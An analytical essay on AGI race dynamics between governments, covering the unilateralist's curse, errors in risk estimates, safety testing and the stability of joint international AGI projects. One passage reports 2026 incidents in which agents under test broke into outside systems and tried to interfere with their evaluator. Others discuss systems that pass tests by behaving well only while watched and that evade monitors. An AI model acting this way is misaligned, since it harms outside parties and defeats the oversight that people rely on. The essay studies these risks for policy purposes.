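Governments could make too many attempts at AGI even if none thought itself better than its rivals. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for the group, and each acts if the action looks beneficial on balance. Their estimates of its value are right on average, but each contains some error. If the action is harmful, one person who mistakes it for beneficial is enough to bring it about, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

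To apply this to AGI, suppose that the true solo risk is 15% and the break-even risk is 10%, so no state should race against restrained rivals. Suppose also that each state's estimate of the solo risk is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. About two-thirds of estimates then fall between 10% and 20%. A single state's estimate falls below 10% about 16% of the time, and the state then wrongly goes ahead.

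If two states each have a 16% chance of going ahead and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84², or about 29%. With five states, it is 58%. A single government that reviewed the question five times, with a fresh error each time, would have the same 58% chance of deciding to go ahead at least once.

Real estimates wouldn't be independent, because governments read the same research and use similar tests. The table shows the chance that at least one state wrongly goes ahead.

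| Number of states | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |

Correlated errors make it less likely that one state will wrongly go ahead alone, but more likely that several will do so together. If the errors are identical, either every state goes ahead or none does. The problem is worse if the shared error is an optimistic bias. Suppose a flawed test makes every system's risk look five percentage points lower than it is, and each state adds its own independent error. The average risk estimate is then 10%, each state goes ahead half the time, and at least one of five does so 97% of the time.

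Bostrom and colleagues assume that the action has the same value whoever takes it, whereas the saviour premium in Tan's model depends entirely on who goes first. But the two problems can occur together. A government that overrates its own engineers is biased towards optimism, which makes it more likely to be the one that acts.

One of their examples comes from the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce a chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

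*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without permission have often benefited everyone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear their advice would have improved history overall, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. They suggest that people may remember the successes better, or that societies used to discourage independent action so strongly that a bias towards it was useful. The objection is weaker for AGI, because one irreversible loss of control could outweigh many useful acts of defiance.

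A state can correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Before acting, it should ask how likely its judgment is to be right if every other state has considered the same question and held back. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires when the agents begin with no view either way. In the AGI example, each state would begin by thinking the true risk equally likely to be above or below 10%, with a spread of five points. Each of two states should then go ahead only if it estimates the risk at below about 7.3%, and each of four only if its estimate is below 5%. If the true risk were 15%, lowering the limit for two states from 10% to 7.3% would cut the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead from 29% to 12%. The calculation assumes that every state follows the rule, and a government with a rival may not want to.

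### What the evidence of 2026 supports

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached outside systems. The most prominent case began in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They attacked systems nobody had told them to target and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. METR, an independent research organisation, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

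Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI later shelved, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Anthropic has reported results from automating alignment research, the step Aschenbrenner's plan depends on, and rated the risk from its Opus 5.5 model as "low". In both cases, Anthropic was judging its own work. OpenAI was also judging its own work when it made its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company has less reason to invent a finding that delays its own product.

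The break-ins are good evidence that developers can be wrong about whether they have contained a system. They are weak evidence that current systems are trying to escape human control, because on METR's account the agents at OpenAI were pursuing something close to their assigned task, though by unauthorised means. Amodei concluded that a more capable system behaving the same way could do far more damage. According to The Indian Express, he warned that within six to 12 months misaligned agents might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

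The spread of incidents across four developers also suggests that the difference in risk between a careful company and its competitors may be small, which would reduce the saviour premium. If the gap is one percentage point instead of ten, the premium at D = 100 is 1, not 10. The American government can't tell from these incidents how its companies compare with Chinese ones, and a developer that publishes its failures can easily look more dangerous than one that hides them.

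Good safety results on current models give only limited support for confidence about AGI. Aschenbrenner thinks deep learning systems have behaved better than many people feared, but he warns against extrapolating from current models to vastly superhuman ones. Many current systems reason in readable English, which lets people check for signs of bad intentions, but he doubts a superintelligence would still reason this way. He also thinks that if AI research speeds up enough, the first serious safety failures could be catastrophic.

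Governments also have a statistical reason to be cautious about their own safety tests. Suppose a government thinks a new system has a 20% chance of being misaligned. Its test never fails a safe system but catches only half of misaligned ones. If the system passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to 0.10/0.90, or about 11%. If the test catches 90% of misaligned systems, a pass lowers the chance to about 2%. But a more capable system might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. If the test then catches only 10% of misaligned systems, a pass lowers the chance only to about 18%.

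The government needs to know how often its test would miss a misaligned system. Researchers can measure this on systems they have deliberately made misaligned, as Aschenbrenner recommends, but a naturally misaligned AGI might hide its goals differently. He also warns against training a system on the monitoring methods that developers use to check it, because the system may learn to evade the monitor, and passing later checks would then be weaker evidence that it is aligned.

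The incidents and the favourable ratings are therefore compatible with a wide range of values for q. They don't show that an AGI project would fail, but none of these assessments would justify a government in being certain that its solo risk was below 10%.

### Who could correct a government's estimate?

Outside evaluators could catch some mistakes. Amodei proposes that each leading AI company give a permanent team of independent evaluators the same access as employees. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

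An evaluator who sees the whole training process, rather than just the finished system, can tell whether a company kept retraining a model until it passed or quietly dropped a test. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He agrees that competition between barely regulated companies invites the worst outcomes, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Evaluators would be more credible if somebody other than the company chose them, paid them and could act on what they found.

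Even good evaluators would solve only part of the problem between states. Evaluators inside American companies might persuade the American government that its own misalignment risk was 15% rather than 5%. But they would tell it nothing about China's risk, and the Chinese government might not believe their reports. If evaluators in both countries used the same flawed tests, they would tend to make the same errors, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

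Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups share information or take a vote. In the example with a true risk of 15%, two states that averaged independent estimates would wrongly go ahead only 8% of the time. If five states held a majority vote and respected the result, the chance of wrongly going ahead would fall from 58% to 3%. If the states' errors are identical, though, that chance stays at 16% in both cases. Sharing information or voting would help most if the states used different methods and didn't compare answers until each had reached its own.

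Scientists have managed something similar. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. But they belonged to one profession in one country. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem reappears between countries when they rely on national laws, because the country with the most favourable view of a technology is most likely to permit it.

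A safety warning is also less persuasive to a distrustful rival when it comes from the country in the lead, along with a demand to keep that lead. Amodei wants democratic countries to coordinate first and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described this proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

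### Does sharing safety work encourage racing?

If the safer state in Tan's example shares the techniques that make its own system 80% likely to be aligned, the chance that its rival's system is aligned rises from 70% to 80%, and the saviour premium disappears. The safer state then prefers to wait once the chance that the rival is holding back reaches 35%, instead of 57%.

The effect of sharing safety techniques with a rival depends on what the rival already believed. If it wrongly thought its own system was just as safe, it would have raced anyway, and the techniques reduce the risk that its winning leads to catastrophe from 30% to 20%. In that case, sharing looks clearly worthwhile.

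But suppose the rival knew that its system was less safe. Without the new techniques, it would have expected to lose 24 by leading and 20 by letting the safer state go first, so it would have held back. With them, it expects to lose only 13 by leading, so it joins the race. In this example, whichever system comes first still has a 20% chance of causing disaster, but the safer state now has a competitor and a reason to hurry.

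Governments probably would not often be this modest about their own safety work. Tan's model assigns no loss to a state beaten by a rival that keeps control of its AGI. If the less safe state counted that outcome as a loss of more than 5, or half the value of the prize, it would race even without the techniques. A rival that is overconfident or afraid of losing seems more realistic than a modest one, which favours sharing the techniques. But a technique that lets rivals trade safety for speed can still backfire, as it did in the altered version of the Armstrong model.

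Governments can also share evidence of danger without sharing a way to remove it. If one state shows that a widely used training method produces systems that deceive their testers, both states have reason to raise their estimates of their own risk, and neither project becomes safer to rush. Evidence that only the rival's systems are unsafe gives a state more reason to race, because it increases the saviour premium. A government that wanted to slow the race would therefore do well to publish its own failures, even though it would most like to keep those findings secret.

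Bostrom and colleagues are cautious about how much disclosure can achieve. Some information is dangerous in itself, such as the details of how a system got past its safeguards, and people often still disagree after seeing the same facts. But two governments wouldn't have to agree on the exact risk. If the break-even level is 10%, the more confident government would only have to raise its estimate from 8% to 12%.

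## Does the risk keep states inside a joint project?

Governments that distrust one another's safety work could form a joint project, in which they run a single AGI programme and share what it produces. But a member can leave and try to win alone, so the project lasts only if each member expects to do better inside it than outside.

Fear of losing control of an AGI discourages a member from leaving a joint project only if leaving makes loss of control more likely. The joint project can lose control of its system too, and its members would suffer as much as if any other project had lost control.

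### Staying or leaving

Suppose a member gets half the prize if the project succeeds, and the project has a 5% chance of losing control. With W = L = 1 and D = 9, staying is worth

0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.025.

If the member leaves, it has an 80% chance of beating the remaining members, who carry on without it. It gains the whole prize if it wins and loses L if they do. If the risk is still 5%, leaving is worth

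0.95 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.05 × 9 = 0.12,

so the member goes. If its departure raises the risk to 6%, leaving is worth 0.94 × 0.6 − 0.06 × 9 = 0.024, and it stays by a tiny margin.

One extra percentage point of risk is enough to make staying the better choice because the two options are otherwise close in value. If both carry a 5% risk of catastrophe, the member's expected loss from catastrophe is 0.45 either way. Staying then offers a 95% chance of half the prize, worth 0.5, while leaving offers a 95% chance of a gamble worth 0.6, so leaving is better by 0.095. Adding one percentage point to the risk of leaving lowers its expected value by 0.096, slightly more than that advantage.

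If leaving adds no risk, D drops out of the comparison, as it does in Tan's model of a race. The member then leaves whenever its chance of winning is above 75%, however bad a catastrophe would be. The table shows how many percentage points of risk leaving must add before the member prefers to stay.

| Chance of winning after leaving | D = 1 | D = 3 | D = 9 | D = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.9 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
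| 90% | 15.8 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 23.8 | 11.9 | 4.8 | 0.5 |

A strong leader that has little fear of catastrophe is therefore hard to keep in the project. Fear of defeat usually encourages racing, but here it helps keep the leader in. If L is 3, leaving is worth only 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 to a member with an 80% chance of winning, so that member stays even if leaving adds no risk.

Staying in the joint project is worth very little in this example, because a member gets half the prize but suffers all of the harm. If the project's risk were above about 5.3%, its members would be better off with nobody building AGI.

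In Aarne and Petrie's analysis, the risk does more to hold an agreement together because they assume that cooperation carries no risk of catastrophe. In their example, a 10% risk from racing deters any state with less than a 74% chance of winning. A 30% risk would raise that threshold to 95%. But if cooperation were as risky as racing, the threshold would be 67% at any level of risk.

They also consider what happens after a member cheats. If an agreement relies only on inspections, its members still own many unrestricted chips, which they could immediately switch to forbidden work. The resulting race might be unusually fast and dangerous. A member that foresees this has more reason to stay, but if it leaves anyway, everyone is in greater danger.

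### How much the loser must receive

States would also have less reason to race alone if coming second paid nearly as well as coming first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* works out how large the loser's share of the prize would have to be. If the loser gets a share S, the winner keeps 1 − S, and going first is better than coming second by

(1 − q)(1 − 2S)W − investment cost.

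Tan finds that states stop deploying at an expected loss once S reaches

qD/(investment cost + 2qD).

In Tan's earlier example, where q is 20%, the investment cost is 1 and D is 100, the suicide region disappears at a share of 20/41, or about 49%.

| Loser's share | Going first beats coming second if the prize is above | Going first is worth more than nothing if the prize is above |
|---|---|---|
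| 0% | 1.25 | 26.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 35 |
| 40% | 6.25 | 43.75 |
| 48.8% | 51.25 | 51.25 |

The share has to be so large because D still cancels and the investment cost is small. Sharing works only by shrinking the reward for going first until it no longer covers that cost. Doubling D raises the necessary share only from 48.8% to 49.4%.

If the two states would split the prize exactly equally, neither gains by building the system first, however large the prize. Each would rather let the other pay for the system, so both might wait even when the prize justified the risk. Tan would accept some excess caution because people can later recover the benefits lost to a delay but can't recover from ruin. A joint project could avoid this stalemate by splitting the costs as well as the prize.

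Tan has in mind a windfall clause, a treaty that redistributes the gains after one side wins. But a winner with a decisive military advantage could refuse to share them. A promise of 49% of the gains is worth much less than 49% to a loser that doubts the winner will keep it. A joint project might make the promise more credible by giving each member some control over the system before it is finished.

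### Unequal members

The members of a real project would differ in strength. If leaving adds no risk, a member with an 80% chance of winning alone will stay only if it gets at least 60% of the prize. The others would expect to do badly in a race against that member, so they should accept 40% or less.

This is compatible with Tan's result, because his 49% is what the second-place finisher receives. If one member always receives 60% and the other 40%, no matter whose engineers finish first, neither gains by hurrying. So a project can have unequal shares, as long as a member can't increase its share by breaking away.

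*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes shares of this kind. The United States would hold 52%, and eight other founders would share 15%: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Another 10% would go to countries that agree not to train their own frontier models, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. The proposal is based on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that began in 1964 under American leadership.

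With W = L = 1, and if leaving is no riskier than staying, a 52% share is enough to keep the United States in the project only if its chance of winning alone is below 76%. Forethought's plan would make leaving harder. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds. If these measures cut the American chance of winning alone from 80% to 70%, leaving at a 5% risk would be worth −0.07, compared with 0.044 for staying at the same risk, so the United States would stay even if leaving were no more dangerous.

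It might also refuse to join on those terms. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note, concedes this in a footnote and suggests a milder arrangement in which each founder could destroy only its own chips.

Members with unequal shares would also disagree about how much risk to accept, because they divide the prize but each suffers the whole catastrophe. With D = 9, a member with 52% of the prize prefers deployment to restraint if the risk is below about 5.5%, while a member with 2% needs the risk to be below 0.2%. The gap would be smaller if the benefits included medicines or other knowledge that every member could use in full. Under Forethought's rules, deployment needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the smaller members could block a system that the United States thought was safe enough. Their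 veto would make the project more cautious, but it would also give the United States a reason to leave.

### Would a joint project be safer?

The first proposals expected a joint project to be safer mainly because it would have no competitors. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a highly secure institution that alone could develop advanced AI, while its members enforced a moratorium everywhere else. They did not assess whether the moratorium was politically feasible. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) gave a reason to pool safety research that applies even without a monopoly. Since everyone benefits from safety research, each country is tempted to let others pay for it. A joint effort could fund more of it and attract researchers from other fields by offering them computing power, engineers and access to advanced models.

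Forethought's 2026 note combines the two ideas. By pooling resources, the members might get far enough ahead to pause for a few months when AI systems start to improve very quickly. The note proposes training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, which the author would gladly accept in exchange for more control over when to stop and start. The plan therefore reduces the risk only if the members actually stop. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that a unified project would let its members better balance development and safety research, but notes that it addresses the dangers only indirectly, by freeing resources for that research.

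A larger organisation can also make more mistakes. Forethought lists bureaucracy as a disadvantage of a joint project compared with an American government one, and warns that incompetence could lead to an AI takeover. Slow decisions are harmless while a project is deciding whether to deploy a system, but dangerous if the system starts misbehaving and nine governments must agree on a response. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) looks to the laboratories that handle the deadliest viruses for ways to make such decisions, and includes plans for responding to global security threats.

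More members also mean more people who could leak or steal the system. If each of nine founders held a full copy of the weights and had an independent 2% chance of losing it to a spy, the chance of at least one theft would be about 17%. Dividing the weights so that a thief needed pieces from six founders would make theft much less likely. But the project has to put the pieces together to run the model, and a spy in the data centre might copy it then.

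Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is more sceptical of centralisation, though it considers merging Western projects in general, not a multinational project specifically. It accepts that a merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but argues that it would also remove competitors who might scrutinise one another's systems or publish safety work to look more responsible. One large project might also provoke earlier and more serious attacks, and its leaders might find it politically harder to pause if its purpose was to beat China. The paper finds the overall effect very unclear, but its best guess is that centralisation would be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power, and would not greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

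China's reaction matters in both Forethought notes. Under the 2026 plan, China would not be a founder, though it could join later. If it stayed out but agreed to stop training frontier models, it would get roughly 1% of the total, out of the 10% set aside for cooperative countries. In Tan's example, giving the loser 1% raises the prize at which a state would rather go first only from 1.25 to about 1.28. The plan also includes a promise not to use AI to violate cooperative countries' sovereignty. If China believed that promise, it could matter more to China than the money.

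Some multinational projects would join the race rather than try to end it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers pool their chips, researchers and data to reach the frontier alongside the United States and China. It estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The main aim is to keep members from depending on American or Chinese systems. Abecassis and colleagues also hope that a responsible project would attract scarce researchers and so push competitors to behave better. Without that effect, a third project would add to the overall risk. If each project had an independent 5% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure would rise from 9.8% with two projects to 14.3% with three.

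By the same calculation, leaving a joint project is most dangerous when the departing member and its former partners both finish their systems and either system could escape control. A 5% risk then becomes 9.8%, which is enough to deter a member with a 90% chance of winning from leaving. If the first system prevents the second from being finished, leaving adds risk only by rushing the developers or breaking up their safety research. Nobody can estimate these effects to within a percentage point, which is the precision the original example requires.

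### The confident member

Suppose two governments each face the choice in that example, between half the prize at a 5% risk and an 80% chance of winning alone. The first thinks any project outside the joint one would face a 6% risk, so it stays. The second thinks its own project would face only a 4% risk, while its former partners' would face 6%. It estimates that the total risk after leaving would be 4.4%, which makes leaving worth 0.184 and staying only 0.025, so it leaves.

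Telling both governments that a catastrophe would be twice as bad raises the first's advantage from staying from 0.001 to 0.091. It also raises the second's advantage from leaving, from 0.159 to 0.213, because the second believes that leaving makes a catastrophe less likely. This is Tan's saviour premium inside a joint project, and the objections about bureaucracy and leaks give a confident member arguments for leaving.

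The member's confidence may be misplaced, but a joint project can at least test it. The other members could ask to see its methods and adopt any that worked. If that lowered the project's own risk to 4%, staying would be worth 0.12 instead of 0.025. Leaving would still be worth 0.216 if its former partners kept using the methods and nobody became more careless. The member would therefore still do better by leaving, unless leaving added at least one percentage point of risk or the project offered it a larger share.
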